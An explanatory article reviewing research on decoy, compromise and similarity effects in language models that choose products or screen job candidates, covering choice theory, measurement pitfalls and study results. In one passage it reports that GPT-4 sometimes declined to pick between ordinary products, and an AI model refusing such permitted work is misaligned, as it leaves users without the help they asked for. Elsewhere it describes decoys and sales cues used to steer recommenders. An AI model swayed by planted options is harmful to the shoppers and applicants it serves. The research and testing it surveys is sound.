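# Decoy effects in language models acting as judges and recommenders

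## What are decoy effects, and how are they measured in a language model?

A decoy effect is a change in the choice between two options caused by adding a third option that hardly anyone picks. Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied decoy effects in people since the early 1980s, mostly with short lists of products. The effects are now also relevant to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies and researchers use these models to recommend products, screen job applicants and grade the output of other models. In each of these tasks, the model is given a list of options, and whoever writes the list can add a decoy.

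### Target, competitor and decoy

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. One costs $1.80 and scored 50 out of 100 in a blind taste test, and the other costs $2.60 and scored 70. Neither is better on both price and taste, so the choice depends on how much the buyer cares about taste. The shop then adds a third six-pack that costs $1.80 and scored 40. It is cheaper than the second, but nobody has a reason to buy it because the first costs the same and tastes better.

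The third beer is the decoy, the first is the target that the decoy is meant to help, and the second is the competitor. This kind of decoy is called asymmetrically dominated because it is no better than the target on any attribute and worse on at least one, without being worse than the competitor on every attribute. Which beer is the target depends on the decoy. If the third beer instead cost $3.00 and scored 70, the $2.60 beer would be the target.

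The attraction effect occurs when adding an asymmetrically dominated decoy raises the target's share against the competitor. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) established the effect and is the source of the beer example. It asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. The students picked the decoy about 2% of the time, but its presence raised the target's share by 9 percentage points on average. A "range" decoy, which is inferior on the attribute where the target is already weak (like the beer with a score of 40), added 13 points. A "frequency" decoy, which is inferior on the target's strong attribute (like a beer at $2.20 with a score of 50), added only 4, and decoys that combined the two added 8. Researchers still dispute how large the effect is in people when the options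 are presented more realistically than as two numbers.

An added option can also shift choices without being inferior to any other option. In the compromise effect, an option gains share because an added extreme option makes it the middle one. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) describes three calculators on which more functions come with a higher risk of repair: 16 functions with a 3% risk, 24 with 5%, and 32 with 7%. None dominates another, and the 24-function calculator is in the middle. In Simonson's data, a $299 television received 48% of choices when it was the middle option and 23% when it was not. Across his five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

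In the similarity effect, which the literature traces to *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972), an added option instead takes share mainly from the option it resembles. A beer at $1.85 with a score of 51 would draw most of its buyers from the $1.80 beer. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) names these three effects as the central ones in research on how context alters preference. The attraction effect is the unusual one, because a decoy usually resembles the target closely yet increases the target's share.

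### The rules that the effects break

To say exactly what is strange about these results one needs probabilities, because choosers are not consistent even when the menu stays the same. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, report that people who face the same pair of roughly equal gambles twice change their answer about a quarter of the time. So write P(i | S) for the probability that a chooser picks option i from the menu S. The simplest theory gives each option a fixed positive strength v and makes its probability proportional to that strength. This is Luce's rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

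P(i | S) = v(i) / [sum of v(j) over all options j in S]

Under Luce's rule the odds between two options are v(i) / v(j), whatever else is on the menu. That property has a name of its own, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For options i and j that appear both in a menu S and in a larger menu S′ which contains it:

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | S′) / P(j | S′)

IIA dates from Luce's work of 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu questioned it within a year, as Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, recount. Regularity is a weaker demand. It says only that adding options never makes an existing one more likely:

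P(i | S′) ≤ P(i | S)

Anyone who satisfies IIA satisfies regularity as well. If the odds among the old options stay fixed, a newcomer with probability d shrinks all of them by the same factor, 1 − d, and none can grow. It follows that a violation of regularity is always a violation of IIA, while the reverse does not hold. (Rieskamp and colleagues call the two principles logically unconnected, but they use the name IIA for a different condition, one equivalent to a strong form of transitivity between pairs.)

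Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) explain in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that the similarity effect violates IIA but not regularity. The classic attraction effect violates both. The 1982 experiment drew so much attention because five years earlier Luce had described regularity as the one general property of choice probabilities that no data had yet refuted. The compromise effect always violates IIA but only sometimes violates regularity. Simonson pointed out that the new neighbouring option takes some buyers from the middle option but also makes it look like the safe choice, so the middle option's total share may rise or fall. The effect requires only that the middle option's share rise relative to the old rival's.

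The following numbers are invented. In the first row, the target and competitor are the only options, and a chooser chooses each equally often. Each later row shows a possible result of adding a third option.

| Menu | Target | Competitor | Added option | Odds, target to competitor | Log-odds shift | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 50% | 50% | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| Strong decoy effect | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.58 | +0.46 | regularity and IIA |
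| Weaker decoy effect | 48% | 42% | 10% | 1.14 | +0.13 | IIA only |
| Similarity effect | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0.67 | −0.41 | IIA only |
| Luce's rule | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.00 | 0 | none |

The log-odds shift is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds between two options, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For the strong effect, it is ln(60/38) − ln(50/50), or about 0.46. The shift is convenient for comparing experiments because it is zero whenever IIA holds and does not depend on how often the added option is chosen.

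Studies can reach different conclusions from the row with the weaker effect. A researcher who compares raw shares sees the target fall from 50% to 48% and reports no attraction effect, or perhaps a small reversal. A researcher who excludes choices of the decoy finds that the target has 48 of the remaining 90, or 53%, and reports an effect. Both have counted correctly. The decoy takes some choices for itself and also shifts the remaining choices toward the target. Huber and colleagues called these effects substitution and distortion, and warned that substitution can hide distortion. The trade-off affected their own results. When 93 of the students chose again without the decoy, 109 answers had switched between target and competitor, and 63% of those switches favoured the target when the decoy was present, which was significant at the 5% level. Counting the few choices of the decoy as losses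 for the target lowered the figure to 59%, which was significant only at the 10% level.

A report that a model "shows no decoy effect" should be rechecked if the model often picked the decoy, because the lack of a rise in the target's raw share shows only that regularity held.

### Getting choice probabilities out of a language model

An experimenter can estimate P(i | S) directly from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers. The experimenter lists the options under the labels A, B and C and asks for a single letter. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The experimenter then takes the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C"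 and rescales them to add up to one.

Softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, with exp(score) in the place of v, and it would be easy to conclude that a language model must therefore obey IIA. It need not. The scores depend on the whole prompt, and the decoy is part of the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, a paper on neural models of human choice, give the general form:

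P(j | S) = exp(u_j(S)) / [sum of exp(u_k(S)) over all options k in S]

Because u_j(S), the utility of option j, may change with the menu, the formula can reproduce any pattern of choice. It reduces to Luce's rule only if each utility stays constant across menus. The log-odds shift is the change in the target's utility minus the change in the competitor's. A shift of +0.46 could therefore come from a decoy that raised the target's utility or from one that lowered the competitor's, and we cannot tell which from the choice shares alone.

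Some commercial services do not return token probabilities. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually settles the answer before the model gives its letter. The probability of "A" at that point is then close to zero or one, and it leaves out how much the answer varies between chains of reasoning. The alternative is repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and counting the answers.

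Counts depend on the temperature, a setting that divides every score before the softmax step. For a model that answers with a bare letter, halving the temperature doubles every log-odds, so a shift of 0.46 becomes 0.91 with no change in the model. At temperature zero, the model almost always returns its top-scoring answer, so each option's share on any one menu is about 0% or 100%, and a decoy has a measurable effect only if it changes which option scores highest. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different effect sizes if they use different temperatures.

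Extreme shares cause trouble in their own right. If the competitor never wins in any run, the odds have a zero in the denominator and the log-odds shift is undefined. Yang and Brandenburger give a form of IIA that avoids the division, here with T for the target and C for the competitor:

P(T | S) × P(C | S′) = P(T | S′) × P(C | S)

This keeps the test well defined, but the test is still uninformative if the menu is lopsided. If the target always beats the competitor when only those two are offered, adding a decoy cannot raise its share. Good test menus therefore start with a target and a competitor that are chosen at fairly similar rates.

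A choice share also means something different for a language model than in most experiments on people. When Huber and colleagues found that 43% of students chose a certain beer, the split mostly reflected differences in taste between students. For a language model, a 43% share means that one system chose the beer in 43% of its runs on the same prompt. A thousand runs of that prompt give a precise estimate for the beer menu but little evidence about how the model chooses between cars, so a general claim needs many menus.

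### Order, noise and controls

Real preferences should not depend on the order of the options, and Zhang and colleagues build this requirement into their model. A language model reads its options as a sequence, so its answer may change with their order. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list or its label. It can be mistaken for a decoy effect. If a model favours the last option, and the experimenter always adds the decoy at the end, after the competitor, then the competitor loses the advantage of being last and the target seems to gain.

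To correct for position bias, researchers can run every order of the options and average the results. A pair has two orders and a set of three has six, and the target precedes the competitor in half of them. If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's score, these amounts cancel in the average of the log-odds, but not exactly in the average of the percentages. They may not cancel at all if the position bias changes with the content of the options.

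Sampling also adds noise. Suppose the invented 60–38–2 result came from 100 runs and the 50–50 baseline from another 100. The standard error of the log-odds shift is the square root of 1/50 + 1/50 + 1/60 + 1/38, about 0.29, so a shift of 0.46 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which few researchers would accept as a finding. With 400 runs of each menu, the same shift would be 3.2 standard errors from zero. A direct check is to run the menu without the decoy in two separate batches and compare the shares, since a decoy can't cause any difference between them. People's choices also vary when the options stay the same. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist John Hey in which participants made the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions and changed 11% of their answers from the first session to the second.

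The most important control is the menu without the decoy, because without it nobody can tell whether the target gained anything. Simonson's beer test used a fuller design with three menus. A $1.90 beer took 31% of choices in the pair, 43% when a decoy favouring it was added, and 19% when the added decoy favoured its $2.80 rival. The two three-beer menus are the same length, so any effect of lengthening the list applies to both, and the gap between them isolates the effect of the decoy's placement. But that gap is 24 points here, twice the 12-point gain over the pair. A study that reports only the difference between mirrored decoys will appear to find an effect twice as large as a study that compares against the pair, and it cannot show a violation of regularity.

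It also helps to check that the chooser being tested finds the decoy worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Rath and colleagues distinguish dominance on individual attributes from dominance between whole items. For whole items, the target should beat the decoy nearly always in a two-way choice, while the competitor and the decoy should be chosen about equally often. A decoy can be dominated on individual attributes without showing this pattern. For example, the target might be a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is as wide as the target but shorter, and it is wider than the competitor. But a person who judges by area compares 40 with 50 in both cases, and so rejects the decoy equally in favour of either. A language model that reduces price and quality to a single score could treat a beer in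 the same way. Testing the decoy against the target and against the competitor shows whether the asymmetry exists before anyone interprets a null result.

### Judges and recommenders

Recommenders, LLM judges and decision models differ in how many options they handle at once. A recommender picks or ranks items for a user, usually from a list assembled by a search engine, a shop or another program. An LLM judge is a language model used to grade, compare or rank outputs, such as two chatbots' answers to the same question. A decision model returns a probability for each listed option without generating text, so the experimenter does not need to sample responses. All three can be tested with menu padding, which means adding options that are not meant to be chosen. A decoy is padding meant to make one particular option on the list more likely to be chosen.

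Judging takes three forms. In pointwise judging, the model scores one item alone, such as an essay on a scale from 1 to 10, with no rival in the prompt to influence the score. In listwise judging, the model ranks several items shown together. This is the beer buyer's situation, and the definitions above apply unchanged. In pairwise judging, the model compares two items. If the judging is strictly pairwise, a decoy cannot change the verdict on the target and the competitor, because the prompt contains only those two.

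A decoy can still alter a ranking built from many pairwise verdicts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pairwise judge splits evenly between target and competitor, always picks the target over the decoy, and splits evenly between competitor and decoy. Before the decoy enters, target and competitor each win half their comparisons. Afterwards the target wins three quarters of its comparisons on average and the competitor still wins half, so a ranking by win rate now puts the target first. Rath and colleagues use the same kind of tally, counting pairwise wins as votes, to explain how the attraction effect could arise in people. In the judge's case, the shift comes entirely from how the comparisons are scored, and it disappears if one counts only the direct comparisons between target and competitor.

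## Do language models fall for decoys when they choose or recommend products?

Some do, but the published effects vary in size and direction. In the clearest case, a decoy made the March 2023 version of GPT-4 choose the more expensive of two products 38 percentage points more often. A decoy favouring the cheaper product had almost no effect on the same model. In tests of other models released between 2020 and 2024, the favoured product's share of choices rose, fell or barely changed, and some of these results probably reflect how the researchers built their menus more than any response to a decoy. Very few tests cover the models people use now.

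### Pans, phones, cars and houses

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues ran the most detailed test, which is also one of the earliest, in *Instructed to Bias* (2023; journal version 2024). They adapted the 1982 design of Huber and colleagues, asking language models to choose between frying pans, phones, cars or real-estate properties described only by price and a quality rating. In one example, a $130 phone is rated 40 for quality and a $350 phone is rated 60. The decoy is a third phone that costs $438 and is also rated 60, so it is worse than the $350 phone but still beats the $130 phone on quality.

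The prices came from the websites of American shops and ranged from $9.99 for a pan to $500,000 for a property. The decoy differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or in both. The researchers used four wordings and put the options in every order to correct for position bias, which gave 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 with three. Dividing by the wordings and orders leaves 54 product pairs with an average of four decoys each. The evidence is therefore narrower than the number of prompts suggests, because prompts that only reword or reorder the same choice are not independent.

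Itzhak and colleagues calculated a bias score for each model, which is the target's share of choices with the decoy present minus its share in the pair. A model that picks the target in 70% of pairs and in 90% of menus with a decoy has a score of 0.20. They calculated separate scores for decoys that favour the more expensive product and decoys that favour the cheaper one.

A positive score is a violation of regularity, but a score of zero or below does not rule out a decoy effect. The published scores do not include the shares of the competitor and the decoy, so the log-odds shift cannot be calculated for any of these models.

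### Base models and tuned models

Itzhak and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also makes it more biased. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the model toward outputs that people rate highly. The experiment compared three families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's T5 (11 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. It also included GPT-4 for reference, but without a base version because OpenAI had not released one.

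| Model | Training | Score, expensive target | Score, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | base | −0.15* | −0.17* |
| text-davinci-002 | instruction tuning | −0.13* | −0.08* |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | +0.08† |
| T5 | base | +0.02 | −0.15* |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | −0.18* | +0.20* |
| Mistral 7B | base | +0.03 | −0.05* |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | instruction tuning | +0.24† | −0.03† |
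| text-davinci-003, with one example in the prompt | instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4, with one example in the prompt | instruction tuning and RLHF | +0.38* | +0.05 |

An asterisk marks a score that differs from zero at the 5% level. A dagger marks an average over several products, only some of which gave a significant result.

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF either introduce human-like biases or amplify existing ones. Of the three biases behind that conclusion, the decoy effect supports it least. Every tuned model scored higher than its base version on the certainty effect, the tendency to take a sure prize over a risky one with a higher expected value. In the GPT-3 family, that score rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The tuned models also scored higher throughout on belief bias, in which the plausibility of a conclusion affects whether someone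 accepts the logic behind it.

The decoy scores are less uniform. In six comparisons between a base model and the most heavily tuned version in its family, tuning raised the score significantly in four, lowered it in one (Flan-T5 with an expensive target) and made no significant difference in one (Mistral with a cheaper target).

Even the rises in the GPT-3 family are doubtful evidence of a decoy effect. Itzhak and colleagues found that DaVinci almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. Since they used every order, the target was last in half of the pairs and in a third of the three-option menus. A model that always chose the last option would therefore score 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, regardless of the prices, and so would a model that answered at random. DaVinci's scores were −0.15 and −0.17.

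So a model whose choices don't depend on the products would score −0.17 on this scale, not zero. The rise from −0.15 to −0.02 in the GPT-3 family could mean only that the tuned model's choices had begun to depend on the options. That would be a real effect of tuning, and one that a decoy effect requires, since a decoy can't influence a model that doesn't compare attributes. But it is a weaker finding than the claim that tuning makes models irrational. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that tuning data may contain similar questions with human-like answers, though they did not test this.

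They also list some limits on the comparison. OpenAI did not publish its training details, so DaVinci and its successors may differ in more than tuning. The researchers also read the answers differently for tuned and base models. Tuned models wrote out their choice at the equivalent of temperature zero. For base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidate answers and corrected them for how likely each answer was after the bare word "Answer:". The T5 and Mistral comparisons avoid the first problem but not the second. In both families, tuning raised the score for one kind of target but not for the other.

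Model size had no consistent effect either. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored higher than the 3-billion-parameter version when the target was the cheaper product, but lower when the target was the expensive one.

### The GPT-4 result

GPT-4's score of 0.38 is the best evidence in the experiment that a language model can violate regularity. The target's own share went up, so the effect remains however the decoy's choices are counted. However, this is evidence for only one direction, since the score for cheaper targets was 0.05 and not significant.

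Price may explain the difference. In the phone example, adding the $438 decoy makes the $350 target the middle-priced option. A model that tends to choose the middle-priced option would then favour the target, even if the target's dominance over the decoy had no effect on its choice. A decoy with the target's price and a lower quality rating would separate the two explanations. The dataset seems to contain such decoys, but the published scores combine them with the rest.

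The prompt format also seems to matter. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so Itzhak and colleagues put an unrelated example before each question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. When GPT-4 did answer without the example, the results were similar. But in a smaller test with real-estate properties, Mistral-Instruct's decoy scores fell steadily as the researchers added more unrelated examples. If unrelated examples can weaken the effect, a model's score on a short prompt is a poor guide to how it would behave in a shopping assistant, where the prompt may run to many pages.

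For text-davinci-003, at least, the decoy score also increased with the price gap between target and competitor when the target was the cheaper of the two properties.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the newest models in the test, the two from Mistral, date from late 2023. The scores therefore show that the decoy effect has occurred in a language model, but not that it occurs in the models now on sale.

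### When the added product is worth buying

A decoy is supposed to be an option that hardly anyone picks, but Flan-T5 sometimes chose it. In the two-option menus, the model chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time, so a decoy could hardly raise that product's share. When a still more expensive decoy was added, the model often switched to it, as a model that simply favours high prices would. Itzhak and colleagues attribute the score of −0.18 to this behaviour.

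The same tendency makes Flan-T5's positive score harder to interpret. If the model almost never chose the cheaper product from a pair, a score of +0.20 means that product's share rose from near zero to about a fifth when the decoy was added. This could be a decoy effect, or the longer list could have made the model's answers more erratic, which would help any option that started near zero. Checking whether the cheaper product also gains when the decoy resembles the expensive one would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers tested such menus but reported only the expensive product's share.

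A later experiment has a similar problem, this time caused by the menus themselves. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four models from 2024 at temperature zero: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. He and Liu used GPT-4 to generate between 1,000 and 1,300 scenarios for each of several biases. The decoy scenarios involved choices such as buying a phone, hiring someone or planning a holiday. They measured how often each model picked the target with and without the decoy, then repeated the test after telling the model to adopt one of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

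| Model | No personality | Lowest score with a trait | Highest score with a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.036 | +0.052 (extraversion) | +0.228 (conscientiousness) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.385 | −0.201 (conscientiousness) | −0.066 (agreeableness) |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.128 | −0.147 (neuroticism) | +0.132 (extraversion) |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.103 | +0.021 (neuroticism) | +0.249 (extraversion) |

Taken at face value, the table shows small positive effects in three models and a large reversal in GPT-4o-mini. The personality instruction mattered about as much as the choice of model. Instructing GPT-4o to be conscientious raised its score from 0.036 to 0.228, although research on people suggests that conscientious people may be less susceptible to decoys. He and Liu also tried telling the models to be mindful of cognitive bias, but whether that helped depended on the model and the trait.

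The phone scenario gives good reason to treat the scores with caution. Phone A, the target, has more memory than phone B and a weaker battery, and both cost the same, either $800 or $900. Phone C, the decoy, is meant to be phone A with an even weaker battery, but it costs $600, $850 or $1,000. At $600 it is at least $200 cheaper than phone A, and many sensible buyers would accept a weaker battery for that saving. Phone C's battery is also sometimes the stronger one, because its capacity is 3,500 or 2,500 mAh (milliampere-hours) and phone A's is 4,000 or 3,000. The listed prices and batteries give 24 combinations, and phone A dominates phone C in only nine.

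This makes GPT-4o-mini's score of −0.385 very hard to interpret. He and Liu suggest that negative scores may come from a model overcorrecting for bias. A simpler possibility is that the model sometimes chose the cheap phone. That would lower Phone A's share, but the drop would not be evidence about decoys. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the shares of all three phones.

The positive scores are somewhat harder to dismiss, because choosing the decoy can only lower a score. But the template also lists the target first and the decoy last, and labels the decoy "Phone C (Decoy)". If the models saw the phones in that order, a position bias could have helped the target. If they saw the label, the test partly measured how they respond to the word "decoy".

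### Attraction, repulsion and advice

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) presented a broader test, *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, at the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. They examined several GPT models for the attraction, compromise and similarity effects, and for repulsion, the reverse of attraction, in which an inferior option close to the target shifts choices to the competitor. They report that the models consistently showed all four effects, with some differences from the human pattern. The published version is a one-page abstract without specific model names or effect sizes. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the choice probabilities came from repeated choices or from the models' own estimates.

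The same models showed both attraction and repulsion, which is possible if the outcome depends on details of the menu, such as how far the decoy is from the target and on which attribute. The abstract refers to "context effect maps", which presumably chart this dependence. Without such a map, a shopkeeper who knows that a model shows all four effects still can't predict whether a particular decoy would help or hurt. Repulsion could also explain the negative scores in the other experiments, as could choices of the decoy or a tendency such as picking the last item.

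Xie and colleagues then asked the models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, because people mostly use these systems for advice. The answers still depended on which options were offered. This task is closer to a recommender's than those in the other two experiments, where the model had to say what it would choose or prefer, with no customer to advise.

I expect recommenders to be less susceptible to decoys when customers say specifically what they want. A decoy has the most influence when the choice between target and competitor is close, and the choice is close when nobody has said how much quality is worth. A customer who writes "I have $200 and I only need it for calls" has largely settled the choice, so a decoy can change little, while a customer who asks for "a good phone" has settled almost nothing. Neither of the two experiments with published scores varied what the customer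 wanted.

### Shopping agents and newer models

A model may also do the shopping itself. Kevin Bösch's *Biased Decisions of Large Language Models* (2025) studied the decoy effect in computer control agents, which use a language model to read a screen, click and type. The result is available only second-hand, from a single sentence in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) stating that Bösch showed the decoy effect extends to such agents. Bösch co-authored the later paper, so the summary is probably accurate, but it includes no models, menus or effect sizes.

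Apart from that, no published decoy test appears to report numbers for product choices by models released in 2025 or 2026. One may well exist, since work on shopping agents appears quickly and under many names. Goel (2026), in *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, included the decoy effect but tested GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers both attraction and compromise, but it tests whether models that imitate particular consumers predict those consumers' choices.

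The closest thing to a current test does not include a decoy. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium version of the same product. They varied the sentence before the question, saying, for example, that the shopper was replacing something worn out or was considering an upgrade. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the sentence suggested pleasure or indulgence as when it suggested a practical purchase. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were not reliably more consistent.

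Every menu had two options, so these results cannot show a violation of regularity or of IIA. But they suggest that a decoy test on current models would work better than the early tests did. In the ten models whose answer scores Sun and colleagues could analyse, doubling the premium product's price relative to the standard version cut its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. A model that responds like this is not just picking the last or the most expensive item, as DaVinci and Flan-T5 did. The materials would also be easy to reuse. The researchers wrote five versions of each product, rising in price and quality, and showed two neighbouring versions at a time. Showing three would test for the compromise effect.

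There also seem to be no product tests in which the model ranks a whole list, which is surprising because recommenders usually return several items in order. In the experiments above, when a model picked the decoy as its single choice, its answer didn't show whether it preferred the target or the competitor. A ranking would show this wherever the model placed the decoy.

Luce's rule extends to rankings in a natural way. Suppose the model picks the top item in proportion to each item's strength, picks the next from what remains, and continues down the list. The probability that the target T ranks above the competitor C is then:

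P(T above C) = v(T) / [v(T) + v(C)]

The decoy does not appear in the formula, so an experimenter could have the model rank the pair, then all three options, and compare how often the target ranks above the competitor. Any reliable difference would violate IIA, even if the model sometimes ranked the decoy first.

### Decoys and sales cues

Most research on manipulated AI recommenders tests sales cues rather than decoys. A sales cue, such as a "best seller" label, changes how the target itself is presented, while a decoy leaves the target alone and adds another product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes *Bias Beware* as using cues based on cognitive biases to attack recommenders without access to the model's inner workings (black-box attacks). In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied prices, ratings and persuasive messages in an online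 shop. In a simulated grocery shop, Halimeh and colleagues found that a social-influence cue multiplied the odds of choosing the promoted product by about 37, and preselecting the product multiplied them by about 9. A model could be this sensitive to cues and still ignore every decoy, because a cue may simply raise the target's own strength v in Luce's rule, which doesn't violate IIA. A "best seller" label may even be useful evidence about quality.

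## What happens when the decoy's position is varied in a hiring task?

The decoy helps whichever candidate dominates it, at least in the two 2023 models tested in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024). The study had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo act as recruiters and moved a third candidate through every combination of two qualifications. The models chose the target more often when the third candidate was inferior only to the target, and less often when that candidate was inferior only to the competitor. A third candidate who was inferior to both changed little. These results are better evidence than the product tests that models respond to dominance and not just to a longer list. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

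### Three nurses

In one task the model has to hire a nurse. The job requires a work permit and two qualifications, clinical decision-making and patient care, which the prompt describes as equally important. The candidates differ only in their years of experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The target has one more year than the decoy in both qualifications. The competitor has more clinical experience than the decoy but less patient care, so it does not dominate the decoy.

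The target and competitor each have nine years in total, and the decoy has seven. A recruiter who simply added up the years would rank the decoy below both by the same margin, so its presence would not favour either. If the decoy shifts a model's choices toward the target, the model is not just adding up years.

A third nurse with 1 year of clinical experience and 8 of patient care would test for the compromise effect instead. None of the three candidates would dominate another, and the target would be in the middle on both qualifications. Valkanova and Yordanov describe the target in such a set as the most balanced candidate, but the target's 3 and 6 years are no more balanced than the other original candidate's 6 and 3. A gain for the target would therefore be explained by a preference for the middle candidate, not by a general preference for all-rounders.

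The tasks for full-stack developers, welders and house cleaners used the same numbers. The tasks for mechanical engineers and social psychologists replaced one of the two counts of years with a degree. In these two tasks, the target had a PhD and 3 years, the competitor a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy a master's degree and 2 years.

### From single letters to shares

Each prompt asked for only one letter. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. Valkanova and Yordanov added the probabilities of each letter's variants, such as "A" and "a", rescaled the totals and averaged the results over all six candidate orders. The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo did not return these probabilities, so the researchers sampled 100 answers for each order at temperature 1, or 600 answers per condition.

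They defined bias as the change in the target's raw share, following Itzhak and colleagues, and noted that this strict measure should detect fewer effects than looser ones.

With the decoy from the table, the target gained in all six jobs under GPT-3.5. Under GPT-4, it gained significantly in every job except mechanical engineer, at the 1% level in a chi-squared test. The average gain was larger under GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov plot these gains but don't tabulate them, so the size of the effect is harder to cite than its direction.

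Averaging across orders hides some very unstable choices. In a single order, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target was often close to zero or one. In the nurse task, GPT-4 almost never chose the target when the list had only the competitor followed by the target, but almost always chose it when the decoy was added at the top.

If each order gives a nearly unanimous answer, the target's share is roughly the fraction of orders in which it wins. A model that always picks the candidate in a certain position could then produce a 50% share in the pair, so that share is weak evidence that the model finds the two equally good. Using every order keeps the comparison fair, but 600 nearly unanimous answers are closer to six observations than to 600. More extreme probabilities can also enlarge a change in share, as a lower temperature does, which may partly explain why GPT-4 looks more biased than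 GPT-3.5.

### The map of decoy positions

Experience ran from 1 to 8 years, so the third nurse could take any of 64 positions. The target alone dominates the third nurse in only eight of them. Valkanova and Yordanov tested all 64 positions for each job and coloured each one by the change in the target's share. Candidates who would otherwise have been too good to reject had no work permit.

| Third candidate | Example (clinical, patient care) | Effect on the target's share |
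|---|---|---|
| Inferior to the target only | 2, 5 | Rose in both models |
| Inferior to the competitor only | 5, 2 | Fell in both models |
| Inferior to both | 2, 2 | Changed little |
| Better than the target only, but without a permit | 4, 7 | Tended to rise, less consistently |
| More extreme than the target | 1, 8 | Rose in GPT-4, with weaker signs in GPT-3.5 |
| Between the target and competitor | 4, 5 | Fell markedly in GPT-4 |

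(The examples other than 2, 5 and 1, 8 are illustrations of each region.)

List length can't explain the differences among the first three rows, because each list has three candidates. The product tests left open the possibility that a model slightly prefers the target, but that position bias hides this preference with two candidates and weakens with three. If so, the target would gain whoever the third candidate was. On the map, however, the target loses when the competitor dominates the third candidate, and a third candidate inferior to both has little influence.

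The fourth row describes a phantom decoy, an option that is better than the target but unavailable. A nurse with 4 and 7 years beats the target on both qualifications but has less clinical experience than the competitor. She can't take the job because she has no permit. In experiments, such an option can make people choose the target more often, even though it makes the target look worse by comparison. An applicant who has already accepted another job could have the same effect if their record stays in the system. Valkanova and Yordanov found a similar pattern in the models, though less regular than the ordinary attraction effect.

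The candidate with 1 and 8 years is eligible and nobody dominates her, so a model could reasonably choose her. GPT-4 still chose the target more often when such a candidate was present. This compromise effect also violated regularity, because the target's raw share rose. The fall in the last row is less surprising. A nurse with 4 and 5 years is a good candidate, and she may simply have taken some of the target's share. Without the competitor's share, we can't tell whether the odds of choosing the target over the competitor changed.

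The decoy also had to be placed more precisely to shift GPT-3.5's choice than GPT-4's. The effect in GPT-3.5 was concentrated in part of the map and varied less in size. A wider range of third candidates shifted GPT-4's choice, and some of the shifts were larger.

### Why the engineer's decoy failed

The null result for the mechanical engineer with GPT-4 depended on the decoy's degree. The original decoy had a master's degree and 2 years of experience with design software, while the target had a PhD and 3 years. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy a PhD too, the target's share rose significantly.

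This fits a wider pattern in the maps. For jobs that listed a degree, decoys worked best when they had the same degree as the target. Such a decoy differs from the target only in years of experience, which makes the two easy to compare. For jobs that listed two qualifications measured in years, the effect was strongest when the decoy was worse than the target on both. The engineering decoy with a PhD is a range decoy, the kind that worked best on people in the 1982 study. The best decoys for the other jobs were not range decoys.

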